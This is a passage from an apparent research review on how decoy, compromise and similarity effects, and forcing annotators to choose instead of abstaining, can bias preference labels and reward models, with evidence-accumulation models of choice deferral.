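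Full rankings do remove the distortion from the similarity effect in the table. The people who put D first would normally rank B second, because B is so similar, and the pair returns to an even split. Suppose half of annotators prefer a brief response and half prefer detailed ones, and the developer shows one brief response and two detailed ones that are almost the same. The brief response gets 50% of first choices and each detailed one gets 25%. First choices alone give log-odds of 0.69 in favour of the brief response over either detailed one, whereas full rankings give the correct value of 0. The same reasoning applies to Frederick and colleagues' realistic products, where the decoy seemed to take its share mostly from the target. If people had ranked all three, much of the target's loss would probably have disappeared.

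A dominated response can distort the scores even if it doesn't influence annotators. Huber and colleagues explained why no single scale can represent a decoy. If everyone prefers B to the decoy D, B must score infinitely higher than D. If A and B are tied, A must also score infinitely higher than D, so everyone should prefer A to D. But A doesn't dominate D, and some people will prefer D to A.

The same conflict arises when preferences are less extreme. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B, 98% prefer B to D and 80% prefer A to D, with equally many labels for each pair. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put B 2.25 above D and A 1.95 above D. B therefore scores 0.30 higher than A despite the even split, almost as large a gap as in the decoy example. This happens even if annotators judge each pair separately, so it isn't a context effect. A developer would have to look at the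 labels for A and B alone to distinguish it from one.

Another possibility is that responses an annotator has already seen affect later comparisons. Simonson's out-of-stock batteries show that an option can affect choices even when it is unavailable, though the batteries were on the same page as the other options. Huber and colleagues also had 93 of their students choose again two weeks later, without the decoys. The target's share was 53%, compared with 56% when the decoys were present, a much smaller difference than the 9 points they found between separate groups. They thought students had repeated their earlier choices. If so, a decoy can continue to affect choices after it is removed.

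Annotators seldom see the same pair twice, so they seldom have an old answer to repeat. They are more likely to compare B with D and then B with A. The shopping experiments suggest that the first comparison could change how they judge the second, in either direction. B's easy win over D might make B look better against A, or D's faults might make B look worse because the two are alike.

Such shifts can be random noise or systematic bias, depending on which responses appear together. If every kind of response is equally likely to have a decoy, the shifts should largely cancel out across prompts. But if a language model writes five responses to each prompt and usually makes four of them long, a long response is much more likely than a short one to appear with a slightly worse version of itself. An attraction effect would then favour long responses, while a similarity effect would work against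 them if annotators picked only the best response. The compromise effect favours the middle of whatever range the developer shows, so it could teach a reward model to prefer responses of medium length or moderate tone.

### Decoys and AI judges

AI judges can also show context effects. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as recruiters for six jobs. In one case, the first nurse had three years' experience of clinical decision-making and six of patient care, while the second had six and three. The decoy had two and five, so only the first nurse was better than the decoy in both respects. They averaged the results over every order of the candidates because both models strongly favoured certain positions.

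Adding a decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target for all six jobs, and GPT-4 for five of the six. Warning the models about decoys didn't remove the effect. GPT-4 also showed strong signs of a compromise effect, and GPT-3.5 weaker ones. Both models are now old, and the candidates were described mainly by numbers, the format that produces the most reliable attraction effects in people. A developer who has an AI judge pick the best of several responses could check for the effect by having the judge compare the same responses in pairs.

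## Which option people pick when they may not abstain

When developers don't let annotators abstain, some labels come from people who would rather have abstained. These labels add only random noise if those people split evenly between the two responses, but they add systematic bias if those people lean towards one kind of response, such as the more cautious one. Marketing researchers have found signs of such a lean among consumers, but their results are inconsistent.

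### When forcing adds only noise

Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot why her tomato plants are dying. The all-round response lists the common causes and is fairly useful and fairly clear. The bold response diagnoses blight and tells her exactly what to do, which is much more useful, but it uses so much jargon that she may struggle to follow it. Of 100 annotators who may abstain, 42 prefer the all-round response, 28 prefer the bold one and 30 abstain, so the all-round response gets 60% of the 70 labels.

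If the same people had to choose, its share would be:

forced share = (1 − d) × f + d × q

Here d is the proportion who would abstain (0.3), f is the share of everyone else who pick the all-round response (0.6), and q is the share of would-be abstainers who pick it when they have to choose. If the would-be abstainers split evenly, q is 0.5 and the all-round response still leads, with a forced share of 57%. If they lean the same way as everyone else, its share stays at 60%. If 80% of them pick it, its share rises to 66%. If only 20% do, its share falls to 48% and the bold response wins.

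Some would-be abstainers may pick the all-round response because they slightly prefer it, and their labels then carry real information. The lean towards that response is a bias if people pick it for another reason, such as its being easier to defend. An even split on average can also hide biases on particular kinds of prompt. For example, would-be abstainers might favour cautious answers to medical questions and bold answers to requests for fiction, which would bias the reward model in both areas.

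Labels that annotators give with little conviction are probably the closest existing data to the labels of would-be abstainers. In the repeat test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants who had called a response slightly better preferred it again in 17 of 29 cases. Coin flips would produce at least that many repeats about 23% of the time, so we can't tell whether these participants were guessing. Even if they weren't, their preferences might have differed from person to person.

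The formula also assumes that people who would choose a response even if they could abstain pick the same one when they can't. Parker and Schrift (2011), in *Rejectable Choice Sets*, argue that the presence of a no-choice option affects how consumers decide, even if they don't take it. If this is also true of annotators, adding an "unsure" button could change the labels of people who never press it.

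Forced labels alone can't show whether undecided annotators tend to pick one kind of response. If 60 of 100 annotators pick the all-round response, all 60 may prefer it, or 40 may prefer each response and the 20 who are undecided may all have picked the all-round one. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this point for raters who find more than one answer reasonable but may give only one, such as someone who thinks a comment could fairly count as toxic or not toxic. Even if raters never make mistakes, their forced answers show what they find reasonable only if the form has a separate answer for each possible view.

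Guerdan and colleagues also simulated using human ratings to pick the best of several AI judges. How raters resolved ambiguous cases affected the result more than a high rate of random error did, and the choice of judge was least reliable when people and AI judges leaned in opposite directions. One rating per item from a form that covered every view worked as well as three from a form that didn't. Because these raters were simulated and the paper's real data were toxicity ratings of single comments, the work shows that a lean can matter but doesn't establish whether annotators have one.

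### Average and middle options

In 2003 Dhar and Simonson compared choices that people had to make with choices they could defer. *The dynamics of deferred decision* summarises three of their findings. When people could defer, an option that was average on everything lost more of its share than one that was very good in one respect and poor in another. The compromise effect became weaker, so being in the middle of a set helped an option less. But the attraction effect became stronger, so a decoy did more to help the option that dominated it.

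In Dhar and Simonson's account, people who find a trade-off difficult can avoid it by picking a safe option or by declining to choose. Someone who can't decide how much clarity to give up for usefulness, for example, can take a response that is acceptable on both, or not choose at all. When people have to choose, more of them pick the safe option, so the average option gains share. A middle option gains for the same reason.

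A decoy works differently because it gives people a reason to choose the option that dominates it, so fewer of those who pick that option defer when they can. In the earlier example with a decoy, 40 of 100 annotators picked response A, 55 picked B and 5 picked the decoy. Suppose 12 of those who picked A, 6 of those who picked B and 2 of those who picked the decoy would rather abstain. Letting them abstain raises B's share of the labels for A and B from 58% to 64%. If A and B would still split evenly without the decoy when annotators can abstain, then allowing abstention has increased the attraction effect.

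If annotators behaved like this, forced labels would overstate the appeal of average and middle responses and understate the attraction effect. Letting annotators abstain would then reduce the bias toward average and middle responses but strengthen the attraction effect. The stronger attraction effect matters only if decoys influence people who are reading whole paragraphs, which Frederick and colleagues' experiments give reason to doubt.

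The account rests partly on the idea that safe options are easy to defend, but the evidence for that is limited. Simonson reported that the compromise effect tended to be stronger among students who expected to justify their choices, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. *The dynamics of deferred decision* offers an explanation that doesn't involve safety. In its model, people tend to choose extreme options early or not at all, while they take longer to settle on average options, so people who can defer often do so before they have settled on an average option.

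Free choices are also a debatable standard. A shopper can leave without buying anything, but a chatbot has to give the gardener some answer. If most annotators who would have abstained would rather she got the all-round response, only forced labels record that preference. The case for calling the lean a bias is strongest when annotators are protecting themselves, for instance because they expect a supervisor to check their answers.

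Chernev (2005), in *Context Effects without a Context*, distinguishes all-average options, whose attributes are each middling by some outside standard regardless of the other options offered, from balanced options, whose attributes are about equally good. A response that is excellent in every respect is balanced but not average, so Dhar and Simonson's result doesn't predict that people will choose it more often when forced to choose. For annotators, the outside standard is presumably the other chatbot responses they have read, so a response that seems bold to a new annotator might seem average to an experienced one.

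### Taking away the neutral answer

*Coping with Ambivalence* (Nowlis, Kahn and Dhar, 2002) reports six studies of what happens to people's attitudes and preferences when the answer scale has no neutral option. This restriction differs slightly from forbidding people to defer, because a neutral answer, unlike a deferral, is still a judgement. It is closer to removing a "Tie" button than a "skip" button, so the work bears directly on scales without a tie, like NVIDIA's.

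Removing the neutral answer changed judgements of options with strong good and bad points more than judgements of options that were average on everything. This makes sense if people choose the midpoint for different reasons. One diner may give a restaurant a neutral rating because the food and service are both ordinary, and another because the food is superb but the waiters are rude. The second diner has strong feelings both for and against the restaurant, so her rating could move a long way when she has to choose between positive and negative.

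People without a neutral answer also favoured the option that was better on the more important attribute. Someone who cares more about food than service can settle her mixed feelings by judging the restaurant on its food. Removing the neutral answer also made people more risk averse. All these results depended partly on how much people enjoy thinking and how well they tolerate ambiguity. If the same is true of annotators, two contractors could recruit groups that respond differently to the same forced-choice form.

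### What this predicts for AI responses

Nobody appears to have tested these findings on pairs of AI responses, but each suggests which response should gain share when annotators have to choose. The gain is relative to the response's share among annotators who choose when they could abstain, so a response can gain share and still be picked less often than the other.

The bold response about tomatoes is more useful, and the all-round one is clearer. We can make the bold response riskier by adding advice to dig up every plant at once, which would be a serious mistake if the diagnosis were wrong. The table also includes the candid and kind responses to the novelist, neither of which is average.

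| Pair of responses | Dhar and Simonson: the safe option gains | Nowlis and colleagues: the more important attribute decides | Nowlis and colleagues: risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-round or bold, equally risky, usefulness matters most | All-round | Bold | No prediction |
| All-round or bold, bold is riskier, usefulness matters most | All-round | Bold | All-round |
| All-round or bold, equally risky, clarity matters most | All-round | All-round | No prediction |
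| Candid or kind, equally risky, candour matters most | No prediction | Candid | No prediction |

The two papers predict different choices when the bold response is better on the attribute annotators care about most. If that response is also riskier, Nowlis and colleagues' findings conflict with each other. The first pair in the table is therefore the most informative to test, because risk plays no part and the two papers predict different winners. Most annotators might follow one rule, or some might play safe while others go by the most important attribute. In the latter case, the would-be abstainers could split evenly even though none of them guessed.

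If a developer tells annotators that accuracy comes first, it becomes the most important attribute, so undecided annotators might pick the more accurate response however rude or confusing it is. The developer may want this, but a reward model trained on those labels would overestimate how much kindness or clarity people will give up for accuracy.

Nowlis and colleagues' remaining result suggests that when responses are rated one at a time, removing the middle grade from the scale should change ratings of the bold response more than ratings of the all-round one. This matters for developers who, like Cohere, derive preferences from separate ratings. Dhar and Simonson's findings about middle options and decoys involve at least three responses, so they apply to tasks like the InstructGPT rankings but not to ordinary pairs.

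Risk aversion is the hardest finding to apply to annotators because, unlike a consumer who takes a gamble, an annotator who picks a risky answer doesn't bear the loss. Her own risk is that a quality check will mark her label wrong, and she might reduce it by guessing what most annotators would say. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, lists risk aversion among the biases that could influence human raters, but it relies on general psychological research and doesn't test this.

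### Finding out which way people lean

Market researchers have a method that would measure the lean. Brazell, Diener and colleagues (2006), in *The no-choice option and dual response choice designs*, point out that when someone picks the no-choice option, researchers learn nothing about which product she found more attractive. In a dual-response design, people first choose between the products and then choose again with a no-choice option available. Annotators could pick a response and then say whether they would rather have abstained. The first answers of those who say yes would give q directly.

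Hung, Liu and colleagues found in *Dual Response in Conjoint Analysis* that people considered their budget when answering the second question, whether to buy, but not when making the forced choice. Shoppers therefore decline partly because they can't afford a product they like. Annotators pay nothing for either response, so shoppers who decline may be poor stand-ins for annotators who would abstain.

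Annotators who know they can take back an answer may also choose differently from those who can't. A developer could check this by randomly assigning some annotators to an ordinary forced choice and others to the dual-response version. If the dual-response group's first answers match the forced group's answers, q is probably a fair measure of what would-be abstainers do under forced choice. If they don't, the second question has changed how people choose, as Parker and Schrift's argument implies it might.

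Neither Dhar and Simonson's paper nor Nowlis and colleagues' appears to have a published direct replication. Evangelidis, Levav and Simonson's 40 experiments tested a different question, whether conflict makes people defer more. But Dhar and Simonson's explanation depends on people deferring to escape difficult choices, so the doubts about that link weaken it even if the shifts in share are real. Until someone repeats the original experiments with larger samples, the results are better treated as hypotheses about annotators than as corrections to apply to data.

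Existing data on people's judgements of chatbots don't show which option people would pick if they couldn't abstain. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* cites survey research in which adding an "I don't know" option dramatically changed the distribution of answers. This shows that many people take the option, but not which answers they would have given without it. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that ties on Chatbot Arena were more common the closer two models were, with a median rate of 21.1% among pairs whose other votes were nearly even. One of its analyses counts a tie as half a vote for each side, which in effect assumes that these voters would split evenly if they had to choose. The votes can't confirm this because these voters didn't have to choose.

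Researchers have started to borrow other experiments from the psychology of choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) tests whether annotators notice when an experimenter secretly swaps the response they preferred for the one they rejected. It would be no harder to compare the labels annotators give when they must choose with those they give when they may abstain.

Some evidence comes from language models that answer questions themselves. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) gave models a neutral option in tests of social bias. One model chose it in 1.4% of comparisons on one test and 99.5% on another, but when models committed to an answer, their preferences were close to those they showed under forced choice. This suggests that they leaned the same way in the cases where they would have abstained. If a model favours one answer 80% of the time when it commits and abstains in 20% of cases,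 splitting those cases evenly under forced choice would lower that answer's share to 74%. The comparison is uninformative if a model almost never abstains, because there are few such cases to show a lean, or if it almost always abstains, because there are few free answers to compare with the forced ones.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) asked models to choose between conflicting sources, with and without "Can't be answered" as an option. Eleven of 13 models ranked the types of source in the same order either way. This counts against a strong lean towards the less trusted sources when models can't abstain, but an even split would also leave the order unchanged. Both results may be useful to developers who use AI judges, but they are weak evidence about human annotators, because models have no supervisor to satisfy and may not find the same choices difficult.

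## Models of how people decide or defer

Nobody has measured which response undecided annotators pick when they have to choose, so a theory that predicts it would be useful. The most detailed candidates are evidence-accumulation models, in which support for each option builds up over time until one option reaches a threshold. In these models, people defer if this takes too long, but if they can't defer, they continue until an option reaches the threshold.

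### How support builds up

*The dynamics of deferred decision*, by the psychologists Sudeep Bhatia and Timothy Mullett, adapts a model that Bhatia published in 2013. Suppose Tom is comparing the candid and kind responses to the novelist. In the model, he thinks about one quality at a time, and his attention moves at random between candour and kindness, sometimes returning to the same quality. While he thinks about candour, both responses gain support, but the candid one gains more. Support fades over time, so older thoughts count for less. Support for each response also slightly reduces support for the other, which psychologists call inhibition.

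The probability that Tom thinks about quality j at any step is:

w(j) = (X(j) + a) / Σ(X(k) + a)

Here X(j) is the total amount of quality j in all the options, and the sum runs over every quality k. Tom is therefore more likely to think about candour if the responses contain a lot of it. The constant a controls how strong this tendency is. If a is very large, he thinks about each quality equally often, whatever the options are.

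If Tom thinks about quality j at step t, the support for option i becomes:

S(i, t) = d × S(i, t−1) − l × (support for the other options at t−1) + V(x) + noise

Here x is the amount of quality j in option i, and V converts it into support. In the main simulations, V is the square root function, a is 10 and the noise is small. A fifth of the support leaks away at each step (d = 0.8), and inhibition is weak (l = 0.01).

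Tom chooses the first response whose support reaches 10. If neither reaches it within a time limit, also set at 10, he defers when allowed to. Ryan Jessup and colleagues proposed this kind of time limit in 2009.

### An easy pair and a hard pair

Suppose the candid response has 7 units of candour and 3 of kindness, while the kind response has 3 and 7. This pair is hard because the two responses have equal totals. In an easy pair, one response has 10.5 units of candour and 4.5 of kindness, and the other has 1.5 and 3.5. Each pair has 20 units in total. The table shows how support grows if we replace Tom's random thoughts with their average effect.

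| Step | Easy pair: better response | Easy pair: worse response | Hard pair: each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 6.6 | 3.6 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 9.1 | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| 7 | 10.7 (chosen) | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| 10 | – | – | 9.4 |
| 14 | – | – | 10.0 (threshold) |

The better response in the easy pair reaches the threshold at step 7, before the time limit. Neither response in the hard pair reaches it until step 14, by which time Tom will usually have deferred. In Bhatia and Mullett's simulations, where attention is random, simulated people defer 10% of the time on pairs like the easy one and 86% on pairs like the hard one.

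Forbidding deferral makes little difference to the easy pair, because Tom would usually have chosen the same response at the same step. On the hard pair, he now has to deliberate about twice as long as on the easy one. If both responses have 9.4 units of support at step 10 and he next thinks about candour, the candid response rises to 10.1 and wins, but if he thinks about kindness, the kind response wins. He is equally likely to think about either, so his label is random noise.

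### Options that gain support slowly

In the model, forced choice produces bias when one option gains support more slowly than the other. Suppose the all-round response to the gardener has 5 units of usefulness and 5 of clarity, while the bold response has 10 of usefulness and none of clarity. The all-round response gains 2.2 units of support at every step, whichever quality the annotator is thinking about. The bold response gains 3.2 when she thinks about usefulness and nothing when she thinks about clarity.

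If she happens to think about usefulness five times in a row at the start, the bold response wins at step 5. No run of thoughts speeds up the all-round response, which reaches the threshold at about step 12, after the time limit. Someone who can defer will therefore pick the bold response early or not pick at all, but someone who has to continue may still be undecided when the all-round response reaches the threshold, and so pick it.

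In the simulations, people who could defer did so 63% of the time and never picked the all-round option. When they had to choose, they picked it 37% of the time. All of those choices came from runs that would otherwise have ended in deferral, so they picked it in 59% of such runs (0.37/0.63). This share is q in the earlier formula for forced shares.

The fall to zero depends on the time limit, and we shouldn't expect anything so extreme from real people. With a limit of 15 or more, hardly anyone defers in the simulations, and the all-round option gets about 40% of choices whether or not deferral is allowed. Its share of forced choices also depends on the rule for attention, and rises from 37% to 64% if attention doesn't depend on the options.

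### Eight findings from one model

Bhatia and Mullett wanted the model to reproduce eight findings from earlier research. The table gives one simulated example of each. The first five rows show deferral rates, and the last three show shares of the choices between two main options.

| Finding | Simulated figures | Must attention depend on the options? |
|---|---|---|
| People defer less when one option dominates the other | 82%, against 92% | Yes |
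| People defer less when both options are better | 85%, against 97% | No |
| People defer less when the options differ more in value | 77%, against 85% | No |
| People defer less when options have different good points and the same bad points than when this is reversed | 85%, against 92% | No |
| People defer less when they can compare the options on the same qualities | 78%, against 88% | Yes |
| An average option loses share to an extreme one when people can defer | 37% forced, 0% free | No |
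| The attraction effect is stronger when people can defer | 59% forced, 71% free | Yes |
| The compromise effect is weaker when people can defer | 60% forced, 0% free | Yes |

The effect of dominance depends on how Tom divides his attention. If he compares the candid response with a slightly worse version of itself, both contain a lot of candour, so he thinks about candour 60% of the time and the better version gains an average of 2.28 units per step. If the other response is equally good overall but strong on kindness, he thinks about candour only half the time, and the candid response gains an average of 2.19. This small difference changes how often support reaches the threshold in time. The difference disappears if Tom divides his attention equally whatever the options are.

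Bhatia and Mullett acknowledge that their simulated rates of deferral are far higher than those in real experiments. They intended the simulations to reproduce the direction of each effect, not its size. Extending the time limit from 10 to 12 lowers the two deferral rates for dominance to 45% and 56%.

### The same choices with and without deferral

To test the time limit itself, Bhatia and Mullett had 58 people rate 100 popular films by how much they wanted to watch them. The participants then saw 100 pairs of film posters twice, once in a block where they had to pick a film and once in a block where they could press a third key if they couldn't decide. The order of the blocks was random, and participants could take as long as they liked.

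Participants deferred 23% of the time when they could. Six never deferred, and two deferred more than half the time. The odds of deferral were about half as high for each extra point in the two films' average rating, and about 31% lower for each extra point of difference between the ratings.

A time limit makes four predictions about response times, whatever determines attention, and all four held:

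| Prediction | Average times |
|---|---|
| Forced choices take longer on pairs that the same person defers when free | 2.58 seconds, against 1.87 on other pairs |
| People pick a film faster when they could have deferred | 1.52 seconds, against 2.01 when forced |
| Responses of all kinds are faster when deferral is allowed | 1.56 seconds, against 2.01 when forced |
| People pick a film faster than they defer | 1.52 seconds, against 1.73 |

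The most useful result for annotation is that people spent an extra 0.7 seconds on pairs they deferred, which suggests that slow labels are more likely to come from people who would rather have abstained. But these people were glancing at posters, whereas an annotator may take a long time because a response is long.

The model fits the speed of the free choices less well. On pairs that people didn't defer, they took 1.87 seconds when forced to choose and 1.52 seconds when free to defer. A time limit explains part of this gap, because it cuts off the slowest choices, but people picked films even faster than the fitted model predicted. They may have settled for less support when they knew they could defer. That would fit Parker and Schrift's argument that a no-choice option changes how people decide even when they don't take it.

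Forcing people to choose also didn't significantly change how often they picked the film they had rated higher, which they did in 83% of cases. If they had guessed on every pair they would otherwise have deferred, agreement with their ratings should have fallen from about 83% to about 75%. The expected fall is smaller if many of those pairs had tied ratings, since ties can't count as agreement or disagreement. Still, the result suggests that some of the forced answers reflected a real preference. Participants picked the film on the left 55% of the time, and forced choice didn't significantly change that either.

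The experiment recorded which film each person picked when they had to choose from a pair on which they deferred when allowed to. Bhatia and Mullett analysed how long these choices took, but not which kind of film people picked. A reanalysis could show whether undecided people tended to pick, for example, the film with the higher rating or the one on the left.

### How long is the time limit?

Bhatia and Mullett also fitted a simplified model to the 49 participants who had deferred at least twice. For the typical participant, the time limit averaged 3.46 seconds and a choice took 1.97 seconds. Time limits varied widely between people, which is how the model explains why some deferred much more than others. After a penalty for its extra parameter, the model fitted 68% of participants better than one in which deferral was unrelated to time. This is a weak test, because any theory in which hard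 pairs are both slow and likely to end in deferral should pass it too.

Penn Today's *People More Likely to Defer Making Decisions the Longer They Wait* reported the estimate as a general rule that people who haven't decided within 3.5 seconds probably won't. Bhatia told Penn Today that the figure would vary with the setting and the importance of the choice, and that buyers would take longer to choose a car.

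This makes it harder to say what the model predicts about importance. If an important decision raises the threshold from 10 to 11, the better response in the easy pair still wins at step 8, but average support in the hard pair never exceeds 10.4. Deferral should then rise mainly on hard pairs. Similarly, Krijnen and colleagues found that importance had a smaller effect in choices between flats when one flat dominated the other. But if people also allow themselves more time for important decisions, deferral could stay the same or fall. Bhatia and Mullett think the threshold is more likely to change than the time limit, but they didn't test this.

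### Other explanations of deferral

People may defer for reasons other than running out of time. Busemeyer, Johnson and Jessup (2006), in *Preferences Constructed From Dynamic Microprocessing Mechanisms*, treat deferral as one more option, which gathers support and is chosen if it reaches the threshold first. If nothing about the other options affects its support, this is mathematically the same as a time limit that varies at random. The two theories differ if the other options inhibit deferral, because a strong option would then reduce support for deferral as well as gaining support itself.

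White, Hoffrage and Reisen (2015), in *Choice deferral can arise from absolute evaluations or relative comparisons*, propose that people apply two thresholds, deferring if the options aren't good enough or if no option is sufficiently better than the rest. This distinguishes annotators who find both responses unacceptable from those who can't decide between two good ones. The model covers only two of the eight findings, the effects of how good the options are and how much they differ.

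People may also defer because they have no complete ranking of the options. In the theory Gerasimou (2016) presents in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, people defer unless some option is at least as good as all the rest. This theory underlies the model with deferral that he later fitted to choices of gift cards. He illustrates it with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones and left with neither, although he would happily have bought either if it had been the only one.

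The theory assumes that people always take an option when it is the only one, but Tversky and Shafir's CD player experiment and *Choice, deferral, and consistency* both found that many don't. Gerasimou makes this assumption to separate indecision from dislike, and offers another model in which people defer when nothing is good enough.

These theories imply different things about forced labels. If people defer because they have run out of time, a forced label shows what they would have chosen after thinking for longer. If they can't rank the options, more thought may not help, and neither Gerasimou's theory nor White and colleagues' thresholds explain which one they will pick when they have to.

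### Too close to call, or not good enough?

*Decision Conflict, Power Logit, and the Deferral Outside Option* (Gerasimou, 2020) offers a simpler model of hesitation that builds directly on the Bradley–Terry model. It can be pictured as an annotator who judges a pair twice and answers only if she reaches the same verdict both times. If each judgement has a 75% chance of favouring A, she picks A 56% of the time (0.75²), picks B 6% of the time (0.25²) and defers 38% of the time. If each judgement is a coin flip, she defers half the time.

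The general version replaces the square with a power p, which measures how hesitant people are:

P(A chosen) = P(A preferred to B)^p

When p is 1, nobody defers. In this model people defer only because the options are close, however good or bad they are.

In a March 2026 revision, Gerasimou compared the hesitation model with a standard one in which deferral has a fixed value, so people defer when they don't much like either option. He used Bhatia and Mullett's film data, and noted that participants had rated the films from 1 to 9, not from 1 to 7 as the original paper says. On one common measure of fit, the standard model was best for 75 of the 100 pairs, and the hesitation model or its two-judgement version was best for 18. On a measure that penalises extra parameters more heavily, the counts were 60 and 34. When Gerasimou predicted each pair from the other 99, the standard model did better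 on 68 and the hesitation model on 17.

For most pairs of films, "not good enough" explained deferral better than "too close to call". The standard model did particularly well on pairs with low average ratings, as expected if people were rejecting both films. Each comparison used only 58 answers, so the result for any single pair is uncertain.

Gerasimou also reports that the hesitation model correctly predicted the most individual answers, 41.6% compared with 35.6% for the standard model. Both figures look too low. At its typical power of about 1.5, the hesitation model always predicts that people will pick the film they rated higher. Participants picked a film 77% of the time, and their choices agreed with their ratings in 83% of those cases, so this prediction should be right about 64% of the time. The measures of fit seem more reliable than these percentages.

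### How to tell the theories apart

One test is to show people the same pair several times. Under a time limit, Tom might defer on one showing and choose on the next, because his attention wanders differently each time. If he can't rank the two responses, he should keep deferring unless he learns something new.

Larger sets of options test Gerasimou's theory more strictly, because it predicts that someone who can't rank A and B will never pick either while both are available. Under evidence-accumulation models, that person could sometimes pick A, and a decoy should make this more likely if attention depends on which options are available.

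A researcher could test White and colleagues' two thresholds by improving both responses by the same amount. People who deferred because the responses were poor should start choosing, while those who found them too close should still defer.

Asking people to be accurate instead of fast would help to show whether they defer when they reach a time limit or treat deferral as another option. Such an instruction should raise the threshold for choosing an option. If deferral has to reach that threshold too, people will take longer to defer. If they have an independent time limit, the limit will stay the same, but more people will reach it before they choose.

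Researchers can also look at how quickly people defer when the options are bad. If people defer because a time limit runs out, they should defer more slowly than when the options are good. With good options, people usually choose before a long limit runs out, so most deferrals come from short limits. With bad options, long limits produce deferrals too. If people instead defer because the options fall below some standard, terrible options should lead to quick deferrals.

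### Who defers quickly

Su, Leng and Shenhav made this comparison in *Characterizing the Causes, Dynamics, and Consequences of Choice Deferral*, using the experiment described earlier, in which a minority of participants deferred often. People chose from sets of consumer products they had already rated, and had to return to any set they deferred. Those who were willing to defer did so faster when the products were poor, the opposite of what a time-limit model predicts.

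Su and colleagues propose that people decide whether to choose or defer by gathering evidence about the set of options as a whole and comparing it with a personal standard. They decide quickly when the set is far above or below that standard and slowly when it is close. On this account, people with higher standards defer more often, so frequent deferrers needn't be slower or less decisive than anyone else. The standard also depends on the task. When participants had to pick the product they liked least, they deferred more often on sets of good products.

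The result doesn't rule out time limits in other settings. Su's participants chose between "Now" and "Later", which may have encouraged them to judge the whole set before looking for a favourite. Bhatia and Mullett's participants had one key for each film and one for deferral. Treating deferral as another option could also explain the quick deferrals, since poor products would do little to inhibit it.

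Extra time didn't make the deferred choices better. When people came back to a set they had deferred, they were less likely to pick the product they had originally rated highest than when they chose without deferring, and differences in value had less influence on their choice. People deferred the sets they found harder, so this doesn't show that waiting did any harm. But it suggests developers shouldn't expect reliable labels just from sending skipped pairs back to the same annotators.

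*The Cognitive Mechanisms of Choice Deferral*, an eye-tracking study by Oberbauer, Su and colleagues, addresses this disagreement. Participants pick a favourite product, judge the overall value of a set, or pick a favourite with the option to defer. Eye movements in the last task would favour the view that deferral is an unfinished choice if they resemble those of people picking a favourite, or Su and colleagues' account if they resemble those of people judging overall value.

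### If the original effects aren't real

The main objection to Bhatia and Mullett's model is that reproducing effects that may not exist doesn't support it. The findings that *A Reexamination of the Impact of Decision Conflict on Choice Deferral* called into question include one of the eight, that people defer less when one option dominates the other.

Bhatia and Mullett took most of their settings from Bhatia's earlier paper rather than adjusting the model until it matched the deferral findings, which makes a failed replication more damaging to the model. With those settings, the model predicts that dominance will lower deferral by about 10 percentage points. If the true effect is close to zero, attention can't depend on the options as strongly as the model assumes. The model could keep its time limit without that assumption, but it would no longer explain the attraction and compromise effects,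 or why people defer less when they can compare options on the same qualities.

Even if all eight effects are real, other models can explain some of them. *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias* (Gerasimou, 2015) accounts for a stronger attraction effect when people can defer, using partial dominance instead of accumulation. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend's evidence-accumulation model produces attraction and compromise effects without making attention depend on the options, because similar options inhibit each other more.

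Some of the model's predictions have support from outside the disputed experiments. The best supported is that people defer less when they like the options more, which both the film experiment and Su and colleagues' experiment found. *Explicit value cues and response caution in value-based decisions* also found that people choose faster when the options are more valuable, in experiments that included snack foods and abstract art. We would expect this if better options gain support faster, though the paper notes many competing explanations.

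The same two deferral experiments found that people defer more when the options are close in value. They used each participant's own ratings rather than trying to create conflict by changing the options, so the failed replications aren't evidence against them. But ratings can't establish that closeness caused the deferral, and Gerasimou's analysis suggests that, for most pairs of films, closeness mattered less than dislike.

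Only one experiment, with 58 people, supports the prediction that forced choices are slower on pairs where people would otherwise defer, but it directly compared the same people making the same choices. The predictions about which option gains from forced choice come only from simulations built to match Dhar and Simonson's 2003 results, which have not yet been directly replicated. If these predictions are right, forced labels are systematically biased.

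## How large the distortion in comparison data could be

In Bhatia and Mullett's simulations, people who would have deferred picked the all-round option 59% of the time when they had to choose. How much a tendency like this would distort a reward model depends on how many annotators would rather defer and how strongly the others prefer one response. Nobody appears to have measured these two quantities together for AI responses, so the calculation below relies on assumptions, although some data can narrow their range.

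### Three cases

The earlier formula for forced shares also gives the chance that a single forced label favours response A. With p in place of f, it is:

P = (1 − d)p + dq

A is the all-round response to the gardener, and B is the bold one. As before, d is the share of annotators who would defer, and q is the share of them who pick A when they have to choose. The other annotators are willing choosers, and p is the share of willing choosers who pick A.

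| Would-be deferrers | d | p | q | P | Log-odds of A over B, willing choosers | Log-odds of A over B, forced labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess, while others prefer A | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| Lean towards A, while others split evenly | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Lean towards A, while others slightly prefer B | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.7 | 0.55 | −0.20 | 0.20 |

If annotators who would rather defer guess instead, A's lead shrinks but A stays ahead. If they lean towards A, the labels show a preference for A even where willing choosers have none, and with enough of these annotators, the labels reverse the willing choosers' preference. In the last row, 55% of willing choosers prefer the bold response, but 55% of forced labels favour the all-round one.

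As before, these figures treat free choices as the correct ones and assume that the option to defer doesn't change them.

Guessing shrinks strong preferences more than weak ones. If a fifth of annotators guess, a 99% preference becomes 89% and its log-odds fall by more than half, from 4.60 to 2.11. A 55% preference becomes 54% and its log-odds fall by only a fifth. But few people would defer when 99% of the others agree, so d should be much smaller for such pairs.

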